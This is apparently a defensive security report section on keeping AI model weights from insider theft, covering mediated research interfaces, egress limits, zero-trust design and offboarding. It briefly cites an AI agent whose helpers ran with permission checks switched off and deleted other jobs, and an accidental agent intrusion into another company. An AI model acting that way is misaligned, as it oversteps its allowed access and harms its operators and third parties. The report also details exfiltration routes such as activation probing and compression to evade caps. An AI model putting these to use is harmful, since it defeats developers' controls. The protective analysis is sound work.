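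At Société Générale, twelve days passed between the first alert about the eight fake trades and the call that exposed them, which gives a rough target for limits on outgoing data. To make copying a two-terabyte model take that long, a developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 15 megabits per second, or about 4 if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. Even twelve days is optimistic, because the bank had missed directly linked alerts since June 2006. Segregation of duties therefore makes a theft less likely to succeed mainly when the second person has to act before any data can leave.

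## Research interfaces that keep raw weights out of reach

If researchers never handle the weight files, a developer has less need of a second person to stop the files from leaving. A mediated interface lets researchers work on a model without being able to read or copy its raw weights. A program running next to the weights takes the researcher's prompt, code or training examples, does the work, and returns only the result. This lowers s even for an employee who waits for a genuine task and gets an honest approval.

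The protection a research interface gives depends on how much data it can return. A researcher who questions a model needs a few kilobytes of text, but one who studies its internals may want more data than the weights contain.

### What each kind of research needs

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) lists four ways of using a model: sampling its answers, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a coarser scale for outside evaluators. Black-box access gives only the model's answers, grey-box access adds a limited view of its internals, and white-box access includes the weights. A developer can grade its own staff's access in the same way, and most research doesn't require white-box access.

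| Research | What an interface can offer | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The same text service that customers use | Almost nothing |
| Evaluation (scoring the model on test tasks) | A service that runs the tests and returns scores and selected answers | Full transcripts of very large test runs, if output is capped |
| Fine-tuning | A service that takes training data and stores the new version beside the original | Some freedom to invent training methods |
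| Reading activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) | A service that runs the analysis beside the model and returns a summary | Bulk downloads of activations |
| Editing weights | A service that applies a change to a temporary copy and reports the effect | A direct look at the values |

Activations are the hardest case because of their volume. Suppose a model represents each token at each layer with 10,000 two-byte numbers. One gigabyte then holds one layer's activations for 50,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. If the model has 100 layers, one gigabyte holds the activations from all of them for 500 tokens, about a page. Some interpretability methods train another model on activations and need far more than that, so the training has to happen where the weights are.

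### RAND's three designs

RAND's SL3 benchmark bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. The security team can choose among three kinds of interface.

The most restrictive kind of interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. RAND describes two such functions for fine-tuning. One takes text in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The researcher works out how that output should change, and the other function carries the correction back through the network. Researchers can therefore try new ways of scoring answers without seeing the weights.

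The review has to catch indirect ways of copying the weights as well as obvious ones. A function that returns the weight at a given position would let a thief copy them all by running it once for each weight. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply any loss function and see the result. A loss function normally measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, but an engineer could write one that returns the value of a chosen weight.

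The second design is the output-limited server, which RAND would open to at most 100 people. In RAND's example, the server has two connections, one that only accepts code and data and another that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50.

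These quotas protect much better against theft through one account than through several. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, partly because a thief might need only some sections of the model. For a one-terabyte model, that leaves 100 gigabytes. One researcher would need more than eight years to take that much, an outsider who had taken over ten accounts would need ten months, and all 50 accounts together would need two months. The developer therefore has to cap the total across all accounts as well as each person's share.

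RAND's third design is an isolated network in a closed room, which researchers can leave with only what they remember or have written on paper. It suits work that no narrow tool can support. RAND notes that it costs more and is difficult to scale, and that guards may find it increasingly hard to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

### Remote experiments with NNsight

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, already lets researchers study the internals of very large models without holding the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

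1. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python code, using a software library called NNsight.
2. NNsight records the steps instead of running them and turns them into a graph, a structured list of operations and the data that passes between them.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded.
4. The server inserts the steps into the model's own computation.
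5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to a high value, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight also supports gradients, changes to weights and training loops, so a similar service could support every kind of research in the table.

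NDIF doesn't need to hide weights because it hosts models whose weights are already public. Its users work on a copy of the parameters so that one person's experiment can't disturb another's, but this doesn't protect secrecy, since a thief can use a copy as easily as the original. An AI developer that adopted the design would have to cap the size of results and reject experiments that return parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the service while keeping their weights secret, but they tested its speed, not its resistance to theft.

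The graph could make those checks easier, because software can inspect a graph built from known operations before anything runs, whereas arbitrary code can be written to hide what it does. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. That makes sharing the model unsafe, so each user needs a separate and expensive running copy.

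### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose a much stricter design for developers defending against the most capable states. The developer builds a network with no outside connections and, within it, smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and contains the model and the systems that need access to its weights, such as those for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. The design also relies on chips that hide the weights from the machines' operators.

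Only approved programs run in an enclave. The company tests each program and signs it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type a command, look at the result and type another. Prototyping happens elsewhere on the network, where AI models can also use confined environments to run experiments they have written.

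Even with signatures, a thief might combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or merging operations into larger units that the company has verified as a whole. They have not yet determined whether either method is practical for ordinary research workloads.

The enclave therefore also has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which works even if nobody notices a theft. To stay under the limit, a company can remove the model's reasoning text from its answers, or send out totals instead of individual results. It can also send out only a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

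This arrangement would disrupt training across several sites, because the machines constantly exchange large amounts of data and anything over the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible, and suggest daily exchanges of drives as a speculative alternative. They leave the size of the limit as an open question.

### How long the weights take to leave

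An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a system, makes large weight files slow to copy out. One terabyte would take about nine days at 10 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

These figures assume that the thief copies every bit, can use the link's full capacity and sends everything through it. The first assumption is the weakest. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression must keep a model fast to run, but a thief can shrink the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. They reduced a small open model from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data, it scored 54.9 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent before compression.

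A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, fared worse. At 2.26 bits per weight its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent, though Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that models may shrink 100-fold or more, but for that they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test what the model could still do. A developer can reasonably plan for a 16-fold reduction and treat 100-fold as a possibility.

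The table applies this to a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight. The last column is based on an assumed 5 percent chance each day that monitoring detects the theft.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 9 days | 93 days | 1% |
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 2.3 days | 23 days | 31% |
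| 1 bit per weight | 63 GB | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 74% |
| A hundredth of the file | 10 GB | 2 hours | 22 hours | 95% |

A limit of 1 megabit per second therefore stops almost every attempt to take the full file but few attempts by a thief who compresses it well. The earlier illustration assumed that one attempt in 50 would succeed despite an output limit. With the same monitoring, copying would have to take 76 days for success to be that rare, which for the one-bit version requires a limit of about 76 kilobits per second. Shared among 100 researchers, that gives each about 8 megabytes a day, enough for more than a million words of text but for one layer's activations on only about 400 tokens.

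Ten servers each limited to 1 megabit per second together let a thief send 10 megabits per second, so the developer has to measure the total leaving the protected area. RAND's SL3 benchmark applies output limits to only some interfaces. At SL4, RAND extends them to every connection and calls for hardware enforcement, with a suggested total of at most 5 percent of the weights' size per year. Even under that cap, a thief could take a copy compressed to one bit per weight in 15 months, or a hundredth of the file in about ten weeks.

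The constant 5 percent is also a simplification. A thief who sends data slowly may be harder to notice, and monitoring that learns what normal traffic looks like may improve as the theft goes on.

Developers can do little to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues found that training a model to resist compression made its compressed version only 3 to 10 percent larger. They also tested a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but found a mathematical way to undo much of the rearrangement.

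### Why experts disagree about rate limits

RAND did not settle what it calls a "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed over limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

People may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A research server can do its analysis internally and send out small results, but a public service exists to send data out. Brown and colleagues model a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to three terabytes a day. The model's weights take up 3.6 terabytes, so the service sends out that much data in little more than a day. A limit on total volume low enough to stop a theft would therefore also cut off customers.

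The defence then depends on checking that outgoing data really consists of answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief who controls the server would hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking replies to 200,000 fake accounts, using about a tenth of each reply. By their formula, extracting the full weights this way would take 6,000 days. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts this to 188 days, and also sending each user one image a day cuts it to less than four. The obvious precaution is to generate images and audio on separate machines, so that the servers holding the main model send out only text.

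Compressing the answers would allow a tighter limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study with co-authors at Anthropic, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3 percent of their original size by having the model shorten them and then encoding them efficiently. At that rate, the three terabytes a day would become about 90 gigabytes.

They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model on the user's side asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and only the ten answers cross the link. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had first failed and the large model could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 percent. However, much of this gain came from the small model reconsidering its own answers. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19 percent of such problems in school maths, compared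 with 23 percent with the large model's help. On a set of hard competition problems, it did slightly better alone. The ten-question method is therefore far from replacing ordinary answers, while the brief rewrites are closer to practical use.

Anthropic has said more than other developers about using egress limits to protect weights. In May 2025, it introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. In a fuller report, Anthropic called the control experimental and said that keeping weights on networks with no outside connection may one day be necessary. Building the controls also required the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Neither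 account gives the limit, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to Anthropic.

### What an interface still lets out

An interface that never returns weights directly can still reveal them through activations. Many parts of a network multiply their input by a table of weights. Suppose such a part has two inputs and two outputs, with weights 2 and 3 attached to the first input and 5 and 1 to the second. A researcher who sets the first input to 1 and the second to 0 gets back 2 and 3, the first input's weights. Swapping the two input values returns 5 and 1. A tool like NNsight, which lets users set a layer's inputs and read its outputs, permits this, and the experiment looks much like ordinary interpretability work.

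This trick doesn't reduce the amount of data the thief has to take out, which is still one number per weight. An output limit therefore works against the trick even when reviewers miss it, unlike a rule that only forbids reading the weights.

A full fine-tuned copy of a model needs the same protection as the original because it contains nearly everything the original did. Letting a researcher export one for a test elsewhere gives away the model. Some fine-tuning methods store only the changes, in a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, an adapter of a typical small size (rank 16) takes up about 0.3 percent as much space. An adapter is of little use without the original model, so a developer can let researchers move adapters more freely.

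A developer can also mark its copies of the weights to trace leaks. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer's weights, recording when and where the copy was made, and could still read it after further fine-tuning. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark might also lower p by deterring some staff, if they believed it would survive.

The most useful thing that gets through these interfaces is the model's answers, because another developer can train an imitation on them. Egress limits designed for weights barely slow this down. Under RAND's quota of one gigabyte a month, a lone thief would need years to steal the weights but could copy more than 160 million words of text each month. Hurel and colleagues list "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from model theft, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a protected model's outputs as assets that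 need guarding.

An imitation is still worth much less than the weights, because models trained on another model's answers usually perform significantly worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues. Answers can occasionally expose real weights too. Brown and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface. The final layer is a small part of the model, but its recovery shows that developers need to review both how much they return and how detailed it is, such as whether it includes the probability of every possible next token.

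### What researchers give up

The main objection to these interfaces is that they slow research. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly tight access could delay safety research while models are still fairly safe to study. They also acknowledge that little data exists on the benefits and drawbacks of different kinds of access.

The only measured drawback is a small delay. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment, in which a researcher swaps activations between two runs of a model, on NDIF and on a machine the researcher controlled. Sending the work to NDIF added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, but for models with 3 billion or more parameters, the remote run was faster overall. Researchers also avoided loading the model themselves, which takes longer for larger models.

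A shared service may also widen the range of models that researchers study. In a survey of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40 percent on a broad knowledge test, although much better open models existed. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of running large models. Staff at an AI developer would gain less from a shared service because they already have large computers and engineers to maintain them.

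These timings cover only computing, not the total time a researcher needs to complete an experiment. NDIF lets people write an experiment, look at the result and try again, which Thiergart and colleagues forbid inside an enclave. If each correction took one working day to test and sign, a new experiment that needed ten corrections would take two weeks instead of an afternoon. Debugging on a less capable model outside the enclave would remove many of those rounds, but not the ones that depend on how the protected model behaves. Nobody has published a measurement of this delay, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to reduce productivity the most.

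A developer can limit the disruption by first moving the staff who lose least. Those who only sample or evaluate a model can move to an interface immediately. Researchers who need activations can follow once the analysis tools run beside the weights, and the few whose work fits no tool can use the isolated room. Each move takes people out of the group with the highest s, and the developer can use the requests that the interface can't handle to decide which tool to build next.

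## Checking every request: zero-trust architecture in AI research

A research interface protects the weights only if nobody can reach the files some other way. Traditional company networks usually provide one, because anyone who has logged in can connect to many internal servers. Under a zero-trust architecture, the developer checks each request individually and does not trust it just because it comes from the company network.

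### Assuming the attacker is already inside

In *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's reference text on the subject (SP 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network and to treat their own offices as no safer than anyone else's.

Seven principles follow from this. A company should treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect, and secure all communication wherever it takes place. It should grant access one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs, under rules based on the person, the device and recent behaviour. It should also monitor the condition of its devices, confirm identity and permission before allowing access, and use its records to improve the rules.

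Rose and colleagues compare a traditional network to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix freely at the gates, all treated as equally safe. Zero trust moves the security check as close as possible to each protected resource, so that few people and machines share the space behind it.

### Google's BeyondCorp

The idea is older than its name, and Rose and colleagues trace part of it to an industry group's work in 2004. Google applied it across the company through a project called BeyondCorp. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the project, dates its start to Operation Aurora in 2009. According to RAND, hackers in that attack used targeted phishing to get at the trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explained that an attacker who gets past a company's firewall has fairly easy access to everything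 behind it. Google therefore stopped giving its internal network special privileges.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which software sorted each laptop and phone into a trust tier, and each application had a minimum tier. A laptop missing minor updates lost access to some applications, one missing a critical update might reach only the services that could repair it, and a stolen one could reach nothing. Credentials expired sooner on devices that could open more sensitive data.

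Google's zero-trust work was mostly record-keeping. The company combined data from more than 15 sources, which sent about three million changes a day, and a typing error or a swapped part could lock an employee out. To avoid disrupting staff, engineers first copied the old network rules into the new system, then simulated stricter rules on records of real traffic. They found services still running that Google had supposedly shut down. A service that could not meet the new rules got an exception with a named owner and an expiry date that software enforced. An AI developer could grant the same kind of exception to research tools that need full access to weights.

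Under BeyondCorp, Google moved its corporate applications onto the internet and relied on checks on each request to protect them. The move to the internet does not suit model weights because, although staff need email from anywhere, hardly anyone needs to reach a checkpoint from a hotel. A developer can therefore keep the network barrier around its weights and add the checks behind it.

### One request, from laptop to checkpoint

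Suppose a researcher wants to run a test program on a checkpoint. In the design that Rose and colleagues describe, a small program on the laptop and a gateway in front of the storage system handle the connection. With BeyondCorp's device checks added, the request goes through these steps:

1. The program on the laptop sends the request to a central service. At this point the laptop has no connection to the storage system and may not even be able to find it.
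2. The researcher proves their identity with a physical security key, and the laptop proves its own with a digital certificate.
3. The service looks up the laptop's condition, including whether its disk is encrypted and its software is up to date.
4. A component called the policy engine compares all this with the rules for that checkpoint. The rules can require a current grant, a colleague's approval and a particular test program.
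5. If the answer is yes, another component opens an encrypted channel between the laptop and the gateway, for this session only. The gateway lets the test program run beside the checkpoint and returns the scores.
6. The system logs the decision. It closes the channel when the work ends, when time runs out or when a security alert arrives.

On a trusted network, by contrast, the laptop would connect straight to the storage system, which might check only a password or the account's group membership.

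The policy engine can either require a request to meet every condition or add up points and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a security key earns 50 points, a known laptop 20, up-to-date software 20 and normal working hours 10, and a request needs 80. A researcher using a security key on a known laptop would pass during working hours even if the software was outdated. Points are convenient for email, but requiring every condition is safer for model weights, because a strong identity check does not protect against malware on the laptop.

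Rose and colleagues also recommend looking at past behaviour. In their example, a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day triggers an alert on opening more than 100. Measuring the amount of data read works badly for model weights, because a program that loads a model reads the entire file, just as a thief would. The useful signals are which program is reading the file and where the data goes next.

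### RAND's levels and CISA's stages

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes four stages of zero-trust adoption in its guide for federal agencies, the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023). RAND built these stages into its security levels, requiring at least "Traditional" at SL1, "Initial" at SL2, "Advanced" at SL3 and "Optimal" at SL4.

| | Traditional (SL1) | Initial (SL2) | Advanced (SL3) | Optimal (SL4) |
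|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Password or multi-factor login | Multi-factor login, which may include a password | Login methods that resist phishing | The same, rechecked throughout the session |
| Permissions | Permanent, with periodic review | Expire automatically | Last for a session and fit the task | Automated, just in time and just enough |
| Devices | Condition not considered | Some devices report their condition | The system verifies the condition before first access | Real-time risk analysis |
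| Network | Large zones with few internal barriers | Critical systems isolated | Small zones around more applications | Small zones throughout, with connections opened only as needed |
| Access to data | Fixed rules | Some automated rules | Rules consider person, device and type of data | Just in time, with constant review of permissions |

For staff who work with weights, the biggest change is from "Initial" to "Advanced". An "Initial" permission expires but can still open everything in a storage system, while an "Advanced" one fits the task and might let a single program read a single checkpoint. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at Security Level 2 (SL2), which isn't meant to stop them.

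RAND keeps network barriers. At SL2, staff must connect to the internal network, directly or through an encrypted tunnel, before they can work with weights. At SL4, RAND calls for isolated storage, whereas CISA's "Optimal" stage puts all applicable applications on public networks "where appropriate". A developer can follow both only by treating weight storage as an exception. At SL5, RAND adds no further zero-trust stage and relies on a network with no outside connections.

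CISA describes its zero-trust maturity model as a general guide and lets organisations advance at a different pace in each area. A developer could therefore have "Optimal" logins and a "Traditional" research cluster, where every job can connect to every other. When a developer claims to have reached a stage, outsiders should ask which stage applies to the systems that hold model weights.

### Why AI research is hard to fit

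Zero trust works most easily when a person opens an application, does something brief and leaves. Training and research don't follow that pattern.

In a shared cluster, hundreds of researchers may run jobs on the same machines. If the developer checks people only when they submit a job, it trusts every job already on the cluster, and one person's job may be able to read another's files or memory. Giving each job its own zone prevents this, but the machines in a large training run must exchange data constantly, so the zone has to cover the whole run. At SL3, RAND also requires machines that store weights to be separate from less secure uses and not shared with other organisations.

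A training run may last 60 days, far longer than a login session. If the job holds one credential for the whole run, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 30 days on average. If the job renews its credential every hour, the average falls to 30 minutes. Frequent renewal doesn't help if the thief controls the job itself, because the job will keep renewing the credential. Frequent renewal also makes the run depend on the policy engine. If 1,000 machines renew hourly for 60 days, the engine handles 1.44 million renewals, and wrongly refusing one in a million would probably interrupt the run once or twice. Renewing each credential half an hour before it expires leaves time to try again.

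The job also needs its own identity. If it runs as the engineer who started it, it can read everything that engineer can, and it may fail when the engineer changes teams. A job identity can be limited to reading one dataset and writing to one checkpoint folder.

Many researchers work in notebooks, documents in which they type code, run it and see the result immediately. The system checks the researcher when the notebook opens, before the code that will run there has been written. A notebook left open for a week can therefore still have access based on a week-old decision. A developer can repeat the check each time code in the notebook requests protected data, and send those requests through a research interface so that the notebook never holds the model's weights.

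**Checkpoints copied between sites.** A gateway protects only the copy behind it. Rose and colleagues say that data and programs should keep the same protection when they move. A developer can do this by encrypting each checkpoint and having the policy engine control the key, so that anyone who opens a copy at another site has to pass the same check. The protection ends when a program decrypts the file, so that program must be unable to write the weights elsewhere.

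Rose and colleagues suggest that developers using outside cloud providers put a gateway in front of each service at each provider, and warn that providers implement similar functions differently. The developer therefore has to write and test a separate version of each access rule for each provider. The gateway also doesn't check the provider's own staff, who may be able to reach the underlying machines without going through it. RAND's main answer is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while using it. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

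### AI agents that use an employee's credentials

The simplest way to give an AI agent permission to edit code or start experiments is to let it use the employee's login, which gives it access to everything the employee can reach. Suppose an employee can read 40 data stores, one of which holds model weights, and asks an agent to fix a test that needs two of those stores. If the agent uses the employee's login, a mistake it makes or a malicious instruction hidden in a file it reads could expose all 40.

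| Whose permission applies | What the agent can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's | Everything the employee can | The log can't separate the agent's actions from the person's |
| The agent's own | Whatever the developer gave the agent | An employee with less access can use the agent to get more |
| Only what the employee, the agent and the task all allow | The two stores in the example | Someone has to define the task |

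Rose and colleagues foresaw the weakness in the second arrangement, warning that an attacker might trick a software agent into a task that the attacker had no permission to perform. The third arrangement prevents this, because the agent can never do more than the person asking is permitted to do. If the agent starts other agents, each should receive no more access than its parent has, and lose that access when the parent finishes. The log should name both the employee and the agent.

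How narrow an agent's permissions can be depends on the task. Fixing a known test requires little access, but finding out why training has slowed down might require access to any system. The agent can start with a few permissions and ask for more, but an employee who receives dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, as Anthropic found with requests to approve commands from its programming tool.

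Agents also undermine strong logins. For sensitive work at SL2, RAND suggests asking staff to use a security key again after about 60 seconds. An agent working overnight for eight hours might need 480 touches of the key, so someone will be tempted to give it a long-lived password instead. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that software often has to meet a lower authentication standard than people do, and they called the authentication of agents that manage security an open issue. A developer can avoid both the repeated touches and the long-lived password by having the employee use a security key once to approve a short-lived, narrow credential for the agent. Anything that touches raw weights should still need a person each time.

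Incidents in 2026 have made these limits more urgent. In the trade-press opinion article *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) cites OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that traditional controls aren't enough for software that can improvise while holding legitimate credentials. In the Anthropic case described earlier, an agent's helpers ran with permission checks switched off and deleted other jobs. Rules in the cluster itself would have been harder to switch off and could have let each agent delete only the jobs it had started.

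Agents need limits on outgoing connections as well. CISA's "Advanced" stage restricts traffic into and out of applications, so an agent confined this way could contact only approved services. This protects other companies from the agent and closes one route by which it could send model weights out.

CISA counts software as an identity, which brings AI agents under the same rules as staff. However, its 2023 tables don't cover how to divide permissions between an employee and an agent acting for them, so developers have to decide that themselves.

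### What a valid request gets past

Zero trust protects best against people who have no permission to use the weights. Suppose a company has 3,000 laptops, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year that an outsider takes it over. If every laptop can connect to the weight storage, outsiders would take over an average of three laptops a year that they could use to attack it. If only the laptops of 20 authorised people can connect, that falls to one every 50 years. Attackers would then concentrate on those 20 people, as Rose and colleagues expect. If that made each of them ten times likelier to be a victim, outsiders would take over one such laptop every five years, still a fifteenth of the original rate. Attackers who can read the access rules learn whom to target, so the rules need protection too.

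Under zero trust, an employee without permission faces the same barrier as an outsider, but the 20 authorised people in the earlier illustration do not. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider may still reach whatever their account allows. Zero trust alone therefore doesn't change the illustration's rate of one theft every 500 years among those 20 people. It covers the "basic" insiders in Anthropic's 2025 security standard but, by itself, does little about the "sophisticated" insiders that the standard left out.

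The protection that zero-trust architecture offers against authorised staff depends on the rules it enforces. The gateway can refuse a request if the grant has expired, no colleague has approved the request or the program isn't on the approved list, and it does so every time unless someone has tampered with the policy engine. But if the rules allow a researcher to copy a checkpoint, the system will confirm the researcher's identity, encrypt the connection, record the request and release the file.

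## Revoking access when people leave or change roles

If nobody updates the access records after someone leaves, a system that checks every request will still grant that person whatever the records allow. Offboarding means the steps that end a person's access when they leave. It keeps N, the number of people with access, from growing with every departure. It also happens when theft is unusually likely, although a thief may have finished copying before the employer learns they are leaving.

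### When insiders take intellectual property

Much of the evidence comes from CERT, a programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that collects cases of insider crime. Its database held more than 550 cases of theft, sabotage and fraud, the Software Engineering Institute (2011) reported. For a separate paper, CERT's researchers analysed 48 cases of intellectual property theft in detail (Software Engineering Institute (2011)). The Software Engineering Institute (2012) reported that many insiders who stole intellectual property did so within 30 days of their termination, and proposed monitoring departing staff more closely. CERT's Dawn Cappelli told an audience that most do it within 30 days of resigning, according to Silicon UK. These insiders typically take what they work on, during normal working hours, using access they are entitled to.

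Infosecurity Magazine describes another report with a similar result, in which more than half of the thieves took the data within 30 days of leaving. About 65 percent had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. Many had signed agreements not to take anything.

These figures cover only thieves who were caught. Employers probably look harder at people who leave for a rival than at people who stay, so the true share of thefts around departure may be lower. The research is also more than a decade old and concerns formulas, source code and customer lists, not model weights.

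Even so, suppose for a rough calculation that 1,000 people have access, 150 of them leave each year, and half of all theft attempts fall in a leaver's last month. If one person in 5,000 tries each year, as in the earlier illustration, there would be 0.2 attempts a year, 0.1 of them by people in their last month. A person's last month would then be about 80 times as risky as an ordinary month, but only one leaver in 1,500 would attempt a theft in that month.

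### Ending one engineer's access

Suppose an engineer who trains models leaves. Human resources enters the date in the personnel record, and the identity system, which manages staff accounts, reads that record and disables the engineer's account. If the two systems synchronise only overnight, the account can stay open for most of a day. Contractors may be missing from the personnel record because a supplier employs them. If a manager dismisses someone on the spot, that person's account may stay open until someone updates the record.

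Disabling the account blocks new logins. Much of what the engineer opened or created earlier can go on working.

| What the engineer still has | Why it can outlast the account | How the developer ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions, such as a remote connection | The system checked the account only at login | Close every session |
| Tokens, digital passes that programs present instead of a password | Many services accept a token until it expires, without asking the identity system again | Cancel them and keep their lifetimes short |
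| Keys for servers and code | Each server may keep its own list of accepted keys | Remove the key from every list |
| Roles at outside cloud providers | The engineer may have a separate account there | Allow cloud access only through the company login |
| Laptops and phones | They hold files and saved passwords | Lock them remotely and collect them |
| Shared secrets, such as a team password | They work for anyone who knows them | Change them |
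| Running jobs and AI agents | They may carry the engineer's permissions | Move them to an identity of their own, or stop them |

The order matters. If the developer closes the sessions before disabling the account, the engineer can simply log in again.

Server keys, shared secrets and running jobs are the easiest to miss, because there is often no central list that links them to the engineer. Shared secrets are also the most tedious to fix, since every person and program that uses one needs the new version. With a secrets manager, software that hands out passwords and records who has read each one, the developer can at least see which to change. If a training run still depends on the engineer's account, the team will ask to keep the account open until the run ends.

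Small error rates add up across many credentials. If the engineer has 25 credentials and the developer removes each with 98 percent reliability, the chance that at least one survives is 40 percent (1 − 0.98^25). Automatic expiry removes many credentials, and the security team can test the rest after the engineer leaves to see whether they still work.

Someone who leaves may keep their part of a split key. In the earlier example, the key was 42 and each holder had a point on the line y = 42 + 17x. The developer can draw a new line through 42, say y = 42 + 5x, and give the remaining holders new points. Someone who left with (1, 59) and then obtained a new point, (2, 52), would calculate 66 instead of 42. But two people who left with old points could still find 42 together. To prevent this, the developer has to replace the key itself, encrypt the weights again, and destroy any copies that the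 old key opens.

### Ninety-six databases in 56 minutes

Someone who has been dismissed can do a lot of damage through a single connection left open. According to the Department of Justice, a contractor that hosted US government data dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting on February 18, 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Sohaib tried to get back into the network but failed because the company had cut his remote connection and disabled his Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., according to a department court filing.

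Nobody had done the same for Muneeb. At about 4:55 he told his brother that he was still connected. A minute later, he blocked other users from changing a government database and then deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. A jury later convicted Sohaib on charges relating to the deletion. The Department of Justice had earlier alleged that Muneeb stole tax information on at least 450 people from a virtual machine, and that both brothers' company laptops were wiped before the contractor got them back.

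The contractor knew how to cut access, and did so successfully for the twin whose conviction had prompted the dismissal. The case is also a warning about reassessment, because a check that uncovers a reason to dismiss someone also gives that person a reason to retaliate. The developer therefore needs to be ready to revoke access before anyone tells the person. It can do this in a dismissal because it chooses the timing.

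### Access left over from an old job

Old access is easier to overlook when someone changes roles than when they leave the company. A transfer may have no clear last day, the account has to stay open, and the old team often wants the person's help for a while. The person gets new permissions promptly because they can't work without them, but nobody is inconvenienced if the old ones remain.

Suppose a team of 20 people can request access to the weights, and each year five move to other work in the company and five new people replace them. If those who move keep their access and nobody leaves the company, 40 people have it after four years. At the rates used earlier, the expected rate of theft doubles, from one every 500 years to one every 250.

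Permissions left over from an old role can also undo a separation of duties. An engineer who moves from running training jobs to reviewing access logs, and keeps both sets of permissions, can take files and then dismiss the alert. Nick Leeson was similarly able to hide his trading losses at Barings because he kept control of settlements after he began trading.

The simplest remedy is to treat a transfer as a departure followed by a hire. The developer revokes all of the person's access on the day of the move and grants only what the new job requires. If the old team still needs help, the person gets access with an end date.

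AI companies have grown quickly, and their earliest engineers probably hold the widest access. Xuechen Li, whose case is discussed below, was one of about 20 engineers when he joined xAI and worked on components across its technology stack. But xAI describes that access as part of his job, and prosecutors describe Linwei Ding's access at Google the same way, so neither case is evidence of theft through access the person no longer needed.

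### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He pasted text from the originals into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade immediate detection. The more than 1,000 files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

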